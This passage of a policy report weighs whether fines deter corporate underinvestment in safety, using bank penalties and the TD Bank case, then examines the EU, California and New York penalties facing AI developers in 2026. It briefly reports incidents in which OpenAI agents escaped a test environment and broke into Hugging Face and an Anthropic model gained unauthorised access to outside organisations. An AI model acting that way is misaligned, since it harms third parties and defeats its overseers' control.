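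Expected penalties therefore cannot explain most of what hospitals spend to keep their own systems running, avoid lawsuits or recover from an attack. They may explain more of the paperwork, because many recent settlements punish the lack of a thorough risk analysis, a document that an investigator can easily request. Children's had paid for two such analyses, and both recommended encryption years before the theft.

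Near-zero penalties are most consistent with the precautions that hospitals fail to take. The patients whose records were on the Dallas laptop had more reason to want it encrypted than the hospital did, and a hospital that picks a safer supplier reduces the risk for others without being paid for it. On both the moderate and normative readings, hospitals spend on security to protect themselves and spend too little where most of the harm would fall on someone else.

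## Bank penalties, repeat offenders and lost reputation

US health-privacy penalties were small enough for hospitals to ignore, but large banks have faced some of the biggest fines in history. *Do Banks Profit from Failing to Control Money Laundering?* (Ferwerda and Zwiers, 2022) cites an estimate that authorities around the world had imposed $375 billion to $400 billion in penalties on banks by 2019, roughly fifty times the total of all GDPR fines so far. Penalties rose most steeply after 2011 and peaked in 2014, the year Bank of America agreed to pay $16.65 billion over claims that it had knowingly sold subprime mortgages to investors.

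Governments do not count corporate crimes the way they count burglaries, so no official figures show whether banks behaved better after being fined. Researchers have studied what the fines cost banks, how often the same companies offended again and how much risk banks took after a sanction. Court documents in a case against TD Bank also show how the bank's managers set its budget for preventing money laundering.

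### What a fine costs a bank

Ferwerda and Zwiers collected 713 penalties, worth $227 billion, against 36 international banks between 2006 and 2019. They examined whether each bank's profits and deposits were lower in years when its penalties were larger, after allowing for its size, costs, capital and the state of the economy. Penalties averaged $451 million per bank per year, counting years without one.

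An average-sized bank earned about $1.08 billion less before tax in a year when its penalties were $1.57 billion higher. The drop in profit was smaller than the increase in penalties, which suggests that fines did not drive away much profitable business. But banks often set money aside for a penalty in earlier years, so some of the cost may not appear in the year of the fine. The study found the drop in profit among US banks and no significant effect among European ones.

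Customers reacted to fines, but not more strongly to larger ones. The estimate implies that deposits at a typical bank grew about three percentage points more slowly in a year with a penalty, compared with average growth of 7 percent.

Banks' profits fell after penalties for their own misconduct, such as manipulating interest rates or mistreating consumers and investors, but not significantly after penalties for failing to stop misconduct by customers, such as money laundering, tax evasion and sanctions-breaking payments. Larger fines for weak money-laundering controls were even associated with higher after-tax profits and faster deposit growth. For an average-sized bank, an extra $300 million in such fines was associated with roughly $100 million more in after-tax profit.

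Ferwerda and Zwiers suggest that revenue from criminal customers may exceed the fines, or that news of weak controls may attract more such customers, but they could not test either idea. A simpler explanation is that growing quickly and spending little on controls make a bank both more profitable and more likely to be fined. Their method compares each bank with itself, which removes permanent differences between banks but not changes in a bank's growth or spending.

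The researchers tried to isolate the effect of penalties by using election years, when governments may want to look tough on banks. But elections predicted penalties only weakly, and the estimated effect on profits was no longer statistically significant. The finding that banks profit from money-laundering fines is therefore doubtful. It is more plausible that these fines do little damage to a bank's business, because the research on share prices discussed below also supports this.

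The study did not examine share prices, but it builds on an earlier one that did, Köster and Pelster's *Financial Penalties and Bank Performance* (2017). According to a summary on Latest Thinking, a website where researchers present their work, large listed banks had lower pre-tax profits after penalties, yet their share prices tended to rise when the penalties were announced. Investors may have expected something worse, or may have been glad that the case was over. As with GDPR fines, the shares may also have fallen earlier, when investors first learned of the misconduct.

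### Companies that offend again

If fines deter, companies that have paid one should be less likely to break the law again. Lund and Sarin (2021), in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, examined federal prosecutions of publicly traded companies in the United States between 2001 and 2018, including cases that ended in a settlement. After they merged cases about the same misconduct, 272 companies remained. Prosecutors had pursued 51 of them, or 19 percent, more than once.

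Many of the repeat offenders were banks. In 2012 HSBC admitted helping to launder money for drug cartels and paid $1.9 billion. It later paid $110 million to settle a case about fraud in the foreign exchange market, and in 2019 it paid $192 million to settle a third case, about helping American clients evade taxes. UBS appears in the records for five different years between 2009 and 2015.

Repeat offenders paid an average fine of $256 million, compared with $122 million for one-time offenders, but the repeat offenders were also much bigger companies. Lund and Sarin calculate that fines averaged 0.22 percent of assets for repeat offenders and 16.84 percent for one-time offenders. They conclude that large companies may see fines as little more than parking tickets.

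The eightyfold difference is misleading, however. An earlier draft, *The Cost of Doing Business* (Lund and Sarin, 2020), reports a standard deviation of 188 percent for the one-time offenders' ratio, more than eleven times the average, so a few very small companies with enormous fines relative to their size pulled the average up. One company fined twenty times its assets would add nine percentage points to the average for 221 companies. Dividing the average fine by the average company size avoids this problem but gives the largest companies more influence. The table compares the two methods using the draft's figures.

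| Measure of size | Average of companies' own ratios: one-time offenders | Same: repeat offenders | Average fine divided by average size: one-time offenders | Same: repeat offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 16.84% | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.04% |
| Revenue | 19.28% | 0.55% | 0.47% | 0.41% |
| Market value | 19.67% | 0.42% | 0.57% | 0.28% |

By the second method, repeat offenders still pay less relative to their assets and market value, but the difference is about fivefold for assets and twofold for market value. Relative to revenue, they pay almost the same. Banks hold very large assets relative to their revenue, so the many banks among the repeat offenders make the group's fines look especially small compared with its assets.

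It is also unclear whether a fine should grow with the size of the company. Under Becker's rule, the fine depends on the harm and the chance of punishment, so a large bank and a small one that do the same damage should pay the same. Lund and Sarin reply that larger companies can usually do more harm, since a fraud at a bank with 70 million customers affects more people than one at a local lender. That is true of many offences, but Lund and Sarin's data do not include the harm in each case.

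A large company may also offend repeatedly because it has more employees who could break the law, even if they are as honest as employees elsewhere. Prosecutors may prefer famous targets too. The share of prosecutions that involved repeat offenders rose from 7 percent in 2010 to 28 percent in 2011 and 50 percent in 2015. This could reflect worse behaviour, but US prosecutors also began to pursue banks much more actively after the financial crisis. The evidence shows that very large fines did not stop large banks from offending again, but it can't show how often they would have offended without the fines.

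### Counting complaints

To find out whether misconduct was rising more generally, Lund and Sarin used three counts that do not depend on prosecutors. Banks must file a suspicious activity report with the US Treasury when they see signs of financial crime, and Lund and Sarin counted the reports that implicated a bank's own insiders. They also counted consumer complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and whistleblower tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. All three counts rose during the 2010s.

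Each count could rise without any increase in misconduct. Consumers may have filed more complaints as they learned that the new database existed. Whistleblowers can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money the SEC recovers, and news of multimillion-dollar awards probably encouraged more tips. Banks had reason to report more after regulators punished other banks for reporting too little. Companies closed 82 percent of the consumer complaints with only an explanation, and 5 percent with a payment.

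Lund and Sarin acknowledge these problems but doubt that they explain the whole increase. They note that mortgage complaints fell after 2016 while other complaints rose, which would be odd if consumers were merely getting used to the database. But they also note that mortgage complaints could have fallen because fewer borrowers were behind on their payments.

A published reply, *Building Better Compliance*, praises the study for looking beyond the number of enforcement actions, but explains why a trend in misconduct can't show whether enforcement reduces it. Misconduct can increase for other reasons and still be less common than it would have been without enforcement. A better test would compare sanctioned banks with similar banks that were not sanctioned.

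### Binding orders

Besides imposing fines, bank supervisors can require a bank to stop a risky practice or repair its controls, for example through a cease-and-desist order. Delis, Staikouras and Tsoumas (2013), in *Enforcement actions and bank behavior*, analysed 3,688 formal actions against US banks and their parent companies between 2000 and 2010. They followed the banks for a year before and a year after each action and compared them with banks that had faced none.

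The published version, *Formal Enforcement Actions and Bank Behavior*, concentrates on enforcement actions about a bank's financial soundness. After these actions, banks held fewer risky assets relative to their size, and a smaller share of their loans had gone bad. They did not raise more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. The actions worked better when supervisors took them before a bank's finances had deteriorated far, and they had less effect after the financial crisis.

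The results of the 2013 draft were less encouraging. Banks reduced their risky assets after the most serious actions, but their profits became more volatile and their risk of insolvency increased. Delis and colleagues suspected that supervisors had acted too late. Actions against weak internal controls, including money-laundering controls, seemed better timed and limited risk without harming the bank's finances. Actions against individual directors and managers had no visible effect on the bank. This casts some doubt on Lund and Sarin's recommendation to punish executives, although a supervisor's order banning a manager from banking differs from a criminal prosecution.

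These results suggest that an order can change a bank's behaviour when the order concerns something supervisors can measure and check, such as the bank's loans. But the sample also includes fines, so the study does not directly compare orders with fines. A bank in trouble may also reduce its lending without being told to.

Bangor University's *Stricter oversight needed as financial misconduct drives risk-taking in banking* summarises another study, by John Thornton, Yener Altunbaş and Yurtsev Uymaz, of nearly 1,000 listed US banks from 1998 to 2023. Banks that had faced an enforcement action or a class-action lawsuit took more risk, and those that had faced several took still more. The researchers see no sign of deterrence. But the link does not show that sanctions made the banks riskier, because reckless managers are likely both to attract sanctions and to make risky loans. The Bangor research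 also covers misconduct such as misrepresentation, while the published study of formal actions concentrates on financial soundness, so the two results may not conflict.

Enforcement orders against banks can harm people who did nothing wrong. Danisewicz, McGowan and colleagues (2014), in *The real effects of regulatory enforcement actions*, found that severe orders against local US banks temporarily slowed income growth and raised unemployment in the surrounding county, because the banks lent less.

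All of this research concerns banks that authorities had already punished. Much less research has examined general deterrence, the effect of punishment on other banks. Caiazza, Cotugno and colleagues (2018) wrote in *The spillover effect of enforcement actions on bank risk-taking* that they knew of no earlier study of how sanctions affect banks that don't receive them.

### How TD Bank set its budget

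In October 2024 the US arm of Toronto-Dominion Bank pleaded guilty to breaking the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to watch for and report money laundering. The plea agreement includes the Justice Department's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true. The statement is unusually direct evidence of how a company set a safety budget, because it draws on internal emails, meeting records and managers' assessments of their own work.

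TD's senior executives expected every department, including the one that looked for money laundering, to keep its budget the same from year to year. They called this a "flat cost paradigm." The anti-money-laundering department spent less on the US business in 2021 than in 2018, while the US bank's profits rose by about 26 percent. In 2019 the department's head mentioned the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance in an email to the executive responsible for the budget, but the US budget stayed roughly flat.

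Banks look for suspicious payments with automated rules, such as one that flags a customer who deposits an unusual amount of cash. Between 2014 and late 2022, TD added no new rules and removed at least nine, even as the danger grew. From 2018 to April 2024, its system did not check 92 percent of transactions, worth $18.3 trillion. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. One launderer, who had tried many banks, sent most of his money through TD because its policies were the most permissive.

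After introducing Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, TD eventually applied two existing rules to it. They flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But TD limited personal Zelle activity to $10,000 in thirty days, so the rules could rarely catch anyone. Employees asked for better rules, but in late 2021 the department put the project on hold because it was not "an exposed risk or regulatory need".

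TD had already been fined for similar failures when it adopted the flat budget. In 2013 two federal agencies fined it $37.5 million for failing to report roughly $900 million in suspicious payments connected with a Florida Ponzi scheme. One of the agencies, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, criticised the bank's poorly trained and resourced staff.

A competitor's penalty also failed to make TD spend money on testing, even though its managers knew about the penalty and understood the reasons for it. In February 2018 another US bank settled with the Justice Department, partly because it had stopped testing whether its rules missed suspicious transactions. A senior TD manager told an oversight committee that TD always compared its own programme with such cases, and described its testing as thorough. By then TD had effectively stopped testing too, and over the next five years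 it tested only one of about forty rules.

TD's penalties in 2024 totaled about $3 billion, the largest ever under the Bank Secrecy Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks*. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also capped the combined assets of TD's two US banks at their level at the end of September 2024, about $434 billion. A bank loses potential profit for as long as a growth cap lasts, so its managers have a reason to fix the problem quickly. A fine doesn't give them that reason unless they fear another, because the bank owes the same amount whether or not they fix the problem.

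The case partly supports the strong reading, in which expected fines alone set the budget. The note about "regulatory need" suggests that at least some managers asked what the regulator required before they considered how much laundering a new rule would prevent. If they expected a fine like the one in 2013 once a decade, the expected penalty was less than $4 million a year, which would hardly justify rebuilding the monitoring system of a bank with more than 10 million customers. The actual penalty, spread over ten years, was about $300 million a year, so a company that used its last fine to predict the next would have underestimated the penalty eightyfold.

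But the documents contain no such calculation. TD applied the flat budget to every department, regardless of its legal risks, so the rule looks more like routine cost control than a decision based on expected fines. The bank's supervisor, internal auditors and outside consultants had also repeatedly criticised the monitoring system, and a firm that calculated its expected fines carefully would probably have taken those warnings more seriously.

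Customers did not push the bank towards safety either. Executives repeatedly put the "customer experience" ahead of money-laundering controls, because checks on payments annoy honest customers while mostly benefiting other people. The case therefore fits the normative reading best: the bank spent too little given the harm, and neither fines nor customers corrected this. But this is one case, and prosecutors publish such documents only about banks that failed, so a bank that increased its budget after the 2013 fine against TD would not appear in any court record.

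### Defensive reporting

TD reported too little, but the threat of fines can also make banks report too much. In the model in Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), a bank knows more than the government about how suspicious each transaction is, and it must decide which ones to report. It pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but nothing if it reports an innocent one. The higher the fine, therefore, the less suspicious a transaction has to be for the bank to report it.

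Suppose a bank sees 100 transactions that each have a 50 percent chance of being criminal, and 10,000 that each have a 1 percent chance (the figures are invented). Each report costs $50 in staff time. If the expected penalty for missing a criminal transaction is $1,000, the bank reports only the first group, because reporting a transaction from the second would save it only $10 in expected penalties. The government receives 100 reports, and about 50 of them involve real crimes.

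The government then raises the expected penalty to $10,000. Failing to report a transaction in the second group would now cost the bank $100 on average, so the bank reports those too. The number of reports rises to 10,100, of which 150 concern crimes. If investigators have time for only 100 reports and can't tell the two groups apart, they will find one or two crimes instead of 50. The bank's spending on reports rises from $5,000 to $505,000.

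In the example, the bank obeys the law and spends a hundred times as much on compliance, but this spending makes the public less safe. Takáts proposes lower fines, or a fee for each report. With a $100 fee, the bank would still report the first group but would again leave out the second.

The problem is less serious if investigators can sort the reports themselves. A weak report may also become useful later, when the same name appears in another case. Takáts argued that US experience was consistent with his model, but a rise in reports could also mean that banks got better at noticing crime. Lund and Sarin face the same difficulty with their count of suspicious activity reports. They accept that fear of regulators may have made bank employees too cautious, though they think this explains only part of the increase.

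TD had a similar problem. In 2019 a consultant found that outdated settings produced so many alerts that staff could not concentrate on high-risk customers. Removing a bad rule can be sensible in that situation, and fewer alerts don't prove that a bank has become careless. But a bank needs to test its rules to know which ones to remove, and TD had almost stopped testing them. According to the Justice Department, TD made most of its changes to save money on reviewing alerts.

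### What a company loses in reputation

Fines may matter less if misconduct damages a company's reputation. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) measured this loss for 585 companies that the SEC had pursued for misrepresenting their finances between 1978 and 2002. The legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, but the companies lost far more in market value when the misconduct came to light.

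Part of that loss only corrects a share price that false accounts had inflated. Karpoff and colleagues subtracted this correction and the expected legal penalties, and attributed the rest to lost reputation. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar and about $3.08 more. Legal penalties accounted for 36 cents of the extra loss and reputation for $2.71, about 7.5 times as much.

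A damaged reputation costs a company money because lenders ask for higher interest, suppliers want payment in advance and customers go elsewhere. The estimate may still be too high, since it attributes to reputation every loss that the researchers could not otherwise explain. Some of that loss may come from investors who learn that managers lied about profits and conclude that the business is weaker than they thought, which is not the same as a loss of trust.

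Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used British cases to measure reputational loss more cleanly. News of a US investigation often emerges over several years, but the UK's Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange usually announced a case only when they had decided on the penalty, so investors learned about the offence and the fine on the same day. The reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine.

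Share prices fell when a firm had wronged its customers or investors, but the researchers found no reputational loss when it had harmed third parties, meaning people who did no business with it. An earlier version of the paper reported a slight rise in share prices in such cases. Customers who read that a bank cheated its clients have reason to fear the same treatment, but they have little to fear from a bank that failed to stop a drug gang from laundering money, though they may disapprove.

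The third-party cases are only part of a sample limited to one country's financial firms, so the result would be weak evidence on its own, but other research has found something similar. Ferwerda and Zwiers found that fines for customers' misconduct did not significantly reduce profits, and the victims of money laundering and tax evasion are mostly strangers to the bank. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that polluters lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so little of the loss can be attributed to reputation.

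Depositors seem to react more strongly when their own money may be at risk. Delis, Staikouras and Tsoumas (2019), in *Supervisory enforcement actions and bank deposits*, found that total deposits fell by 8.5 percent in the year after US supervisors took formal action over a bank's soundness. Deposits without government insurance fell by 14.5 percent and insured ones by 7.4 percent. The banks themselves may have caused some of the decline, because a bank that lends less needs fewer deposits. But the larger fall in uninsured deposits is what one would expect if depositors were mainly protecting themselves.

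### When the victims are strangers

This matters for AI companies because most victims of a catastrophe would be neither customers nor shareholders of the company that caused it, for example if its AI system helped someone release a dangerous pathogen. The research on reputation suggests that markets would punish a developer much less for such harm than for cheating its customers out of the same amount.

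In the worked example of an expected fine, the firm expected an average fine of 10 after an accident, plus 20 in damages and lost customers, and it spent nothing on safety unless its total loss exceeded 20. Suppose lost customers made up half of the 20. If the victims are strangers and the customers stay, the firm's loss drops from 30 to 20 and its safety budget drops from 0.81 to zero, even though the accident does just as much harm.

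When the victims are strangers, lost customers matter less, and most of the remaining losses depend on the law: fines, damages and orders that restrict the business. The moderate reading, in which fines are one loss among several, is therefore harder to tell apart from the strong reading. The history of industrial pollution, which also harms mostly strangers, supports this. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton studied legal and social pressure on companies in several countries. According to *Building Better Compliance*, the largest reductions in their data, of 80 to 90 percent for some pollutants, followed regulation.

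Reputation could still protect strangers in some cases. Customers may take an accident that hurt other people as a sign that the product is unreliable, especially if the same AI system runs part of their own business. Employees may leave a company they consider dangerous, and Johnson thinks employers feared this kind of reaction after press releases about workplace safety. The harm in the studies of fined companies was also far smaller than a catastrophe. Chemical companies changed their approach after the Bhopal disaster, whose victims were mostly the plant's neighbours, but they may have feared new laws as much as the loss of customers.

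## The fines AI developers face in late 2026

If an AI accident mostly hurts strangers, most of the developer's own losses must come from the law. In late 2026 the relevant laws are a European statute with high maximum fines, a Californian one with low maximum fines, and a similar New York one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The US Congress is considering others, and several states are suing OpenAI. All three statutes fine companies for their conduct, so a company can owe a fine even if it hasn't yet harmed anyone.

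### European fines for model providers

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems, the products that companies build on those models. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, may fine a model provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore sets the maximum only for providers with a turnover below €500 million.

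The Commission has to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and that it did one of four things:

- broke its duties under the Act;
- withheld information or documents the Commission had requested, or supplied misleading ones;
- failed to carry out a measure the Commission had requested, such as reducing a risk;
- refused to give the Commission access to a model for evaluation.

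A missing document can therefore be enough for a fine. Harm isn't one of the grounds for a fine, but the Commission must consider how serious the violation was, so an accident would probably make the fine larger.

Every provider has to document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. Of all the spending the Act requires, spending on these extra duties is closest to what economists would call safety spending. Adopting a copyright policy is a compliance expense that does not help prevent a catastrophe.

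The Act has no separate fine for a company that breaks a promise in its own safety framework. But most of the relevant providers have signed a code of practice on assessing and reducing large-scale risks, and the Commission considers commitments under the code when it sets a fine. If a provider offers during talks with the Commission to reduce a risk, the Commission can also make that offer legally binding.

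The highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, are for practices the Act prohibits, according to the text of the Act reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. Prohibited systems include those that manipulate people in harmful ways or exploit their vulnerabilities. Since 2 December 2026, the prohibitions have also covered systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content depicting people who haven't consented. A developer that carelessly released a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would normally face the 3 percent maximum instead, although the possible harm is much greater.

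National authorities enforce many of the rules for AI systems. But when a company builds a system on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, only the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for AI, can supervise it, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For these systems, *Article 75c* adds a daily penalty of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover while a company fails to comply with certain decisions, such as an order to correct a problem. At the maximum rate, the penalty would reach 3 percent of annual turnover after 219 days. Like the cap on TD Bank's growth, a daily penalty gives managers a reason to fix the problem quickly.

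### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

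A company violates SB 53 if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. The last of these turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, which also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company whose framework commits it to delay any model that fails a particular test could be penalized for releasing the model anyway, but if the framework only commits it to "consider" the result, a violation would be much harder for the attorney general to prove.

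New York's RAISE Act has similar duties and triggers, with a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature first passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, then agreed with the governor to reduce them. Neither state's maximum rises with a company's revenue, so both laws have the same weakness as the fixed caps in US health-privacy law. But neither law has a yearly cap like the one that limited the penalty for the stolen laptop in Dallas, so several violations could cost a company several times the maximum for one.

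### Enforcement so far

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office's "first tool of choice" is technical discussions with providers, and it reserves fines and withdrawals for cases in which discussions aren't enough.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information to AI companies in the last week of August 2026. On 1 September, which some reports give as the date of the requests, it announced that it had contacted more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had already confirmed the first use of its new powers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia,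 according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 26 August 2026). Providers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about large-scale risks, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers.

The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent the requests because it thought the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

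In November the Commission asked both companies for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions may affect safety budgets even without a fine, since a company that has to describe its improvements to a regulator has a reason to make some.

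The Commission has not announced any fine against a model provider. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that formal proceedings against the two companies could begin in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing their replies.

If the Commission opens a case, the companies have a plausible defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures. If the exemption applies, any developer can expect little or no fine for accidents during testing, even when they affect outsiders.

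The rest of the procedure also takes time. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives a provider at least 21 days to reply to the European Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine. Each official step, including a request for information, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, and court proceedings can extend that limit. A provider can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, but the court can increase the fine as well as reduce or cancel it.

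The AI Office may also be too small to pursue many cases. Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, which is little more than one for each company that received a request in August. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the advocacy group Pour Demain considers the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and others point out that the Act's strictest duties rely on what providers declare about themselves. A company that expects no one to check its declarations has less reason to fear a fine, although the AI Office now has a whistleblower channel that could uncover violations a small staff would miss.

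### Bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act. On 24 September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create an AI Safety Board within the Department of Commerce. The board would set enforceable standards, and companies that broke them could owe up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote by 8 October.

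At the maximum rate, a violation that lasted a full year would cost a company about $91 million, 91 times California's maximum for a single violation. A company that fixed the problem within a week would owe at most $1.75 million. The penalty would therefore be large mainly for violations that companies know about and leave in place, and much smaller for a single careless release that does its damage in a day.

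The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), in the House of Representatives, is also only a proposal. If Congress doesn't pass it before the term ends in early January 2027, it expires and its supporters have to reintroduce it. The November elections may have improved the chances of stricter rules. Democrats won both chambers, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys that Uuk cites. But a discussion draft in the House would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mills, which could suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Companies deciding on next year's budget can't rely on either outcome.

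### State lawsuits against OpenAI

Lawsuits are a second source of expected loss. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The eight states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. It also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits.

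California followed on 16 November by suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). This case is closer to the kind of accident that worries AI safety researchers, because the attack targeted an outside company.

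These cases could cost developers far more than the penalties in SB 53, though it is too early to estimate how much. State attorneys general often rely on consumer-protection laws, which set a penalty for each violation. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and a court may count each misleading communication separately. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 275,000 violations. An appeals court later reduced this to $302 million. At $1,250 each, a million violations would cost $1.25 billion.

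OpenAI may win some of these cases or settle them cheaply. Even so, an AI company estimating its legal risk should probably give more attention to old consumer-protection laws than to California's new AI law, SB 53. The two also create different incentives, because SB 53 penalises a missing document whether or not anything goes wrong, while the current lawsuits followed alleged harm and so are closer to a harm-based penalty.

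### What the fines are worth to one developer

OpenAI had revenue of about $13.1 billion in 2025, as CNBC reported in February 2026. The table's estimates of the expected penalty under each law are based on this figure and on the assumption that OpenAI would pay a tenth of the maximum. The probabilities of 1, 10 and 50 percent are also assumptions, since there are no past cases to estimate them from.

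| Penalty | Maximum | A tenth of the maximum | Expected penalty at 1% | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models (3% of turnover) | $393 million | $39.3 million | $393,000 | $3.9 million | $19.7 million |
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices (7% of turnover) | $917 million | $91.7 million | $917,000 | $9.2 million | $45.9 million |
| California's SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
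| New York's RAISE Act, one repeat violation (from January 2027) | $3 million | $300,000 | $3,000 | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| Schatz–Warner bill, one violation for a year (proposal) | $91.3 million | $9.1 million | $91,000 | $913,000 | $4.6 million |

California's maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which OpenAI took in about every 40 minutes in 2025. The EU's maximum for a model provider with OpenAI's 2025 revenue is almost 400 times as large, so even a hundred SB 53 violations, each with the full penalty, would cost only about a quarter of it.

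The assumption that OpenAI would pay a tenth of the maximum could easily be wrong. British Airways paid about 11 percent of the fine the regulator first announced, which was already below the legal maximum, so it paid an even smaller share of that maximum. But the Commission might impose much more than a tenth in its first case to show that the Act has force.

The maximum fine is growing quickly. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). If revenue for the whole year grew at a similar rate, the 3 percent maximum for a fine imposed in 2027 would be more than $1 billion. Delay normally lowers the cost of a fine, but it could raise the cost for a company growing this fast.

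A company that cared only about fines would spend no more on obeying a rule than it expected to save. If it had a 10 percent chance of paying a tenth of the maximum fine, it would spend up to $3.9 million a year to comply with the EU rules and $10,000 to avoid one violation of SB 53. This may be enough to make a company publish a document it has already written, but not to make it keep an expensive promise. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 averaged about $36 million a day. If its framework required it to delay an important model for a month, the delay could cost far more than the $1 million penalty for releasing the model on time. SB 53's penalties can therefore do much more to enforce its paperwork requirements than to make companies follow their own frameworks, unless companies that break their frameworks also face lawsuits or lose customers.

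The table may understate the EU law's effect if managers pay more attention to the maximum fine than to the likely one. British security job adverts rose after 2018, which is weak evidence that managers do this, but the law that raised the maximum fine also changed other duties, which may explain the rise.

### Withdrawal from the market

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". On 11 September 2026, a journalist asked Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Regnier told AI providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

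Under the July 2026 regulation, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs preliminary evidence of a violation and an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health.

If a quarter of OpenAI's revenue came from the EU (an invented share), a ban on all its models there would cost it about $9 million a day in sales, based on its 2025 revenue. The lost sales would exceed the $39 million fine in the table within five days and the maximum fine of $393 million after 44 days. A two-month ban would cost about $540 million, so even a 0.7 percent chance of one would carry roughly the same expected loss as a 10 percent chance of the $39 million fine.

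The company would lose less in profit than in sales, because it would also save some of the cost of running its models. A ban on a single model would cost it less if customers could switch to another of its models. But customers who moved to a competitor might not come back.

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce, citing national security, made Anthropic suspend two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to a company statement reported in The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). Anthropic released newer versions of both in November, so the order did not keep the company out of the market permanently. It still showed other developers that a government may suspend a leading model, whereas no European fine has yet shown them that regulators may impose the 3 percent maximum.

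The Commission may hesitate to impose a ban of its own. It had to assess the practical consequences for European users when the US order came, and it would face the same problem again. A ban would hurt companies and public services that rely on the model, as well as its developer. A developer may therefore consider a ban less likely the more widely people use its products, just as a bank may expect lenient treatment because it is a large employer.

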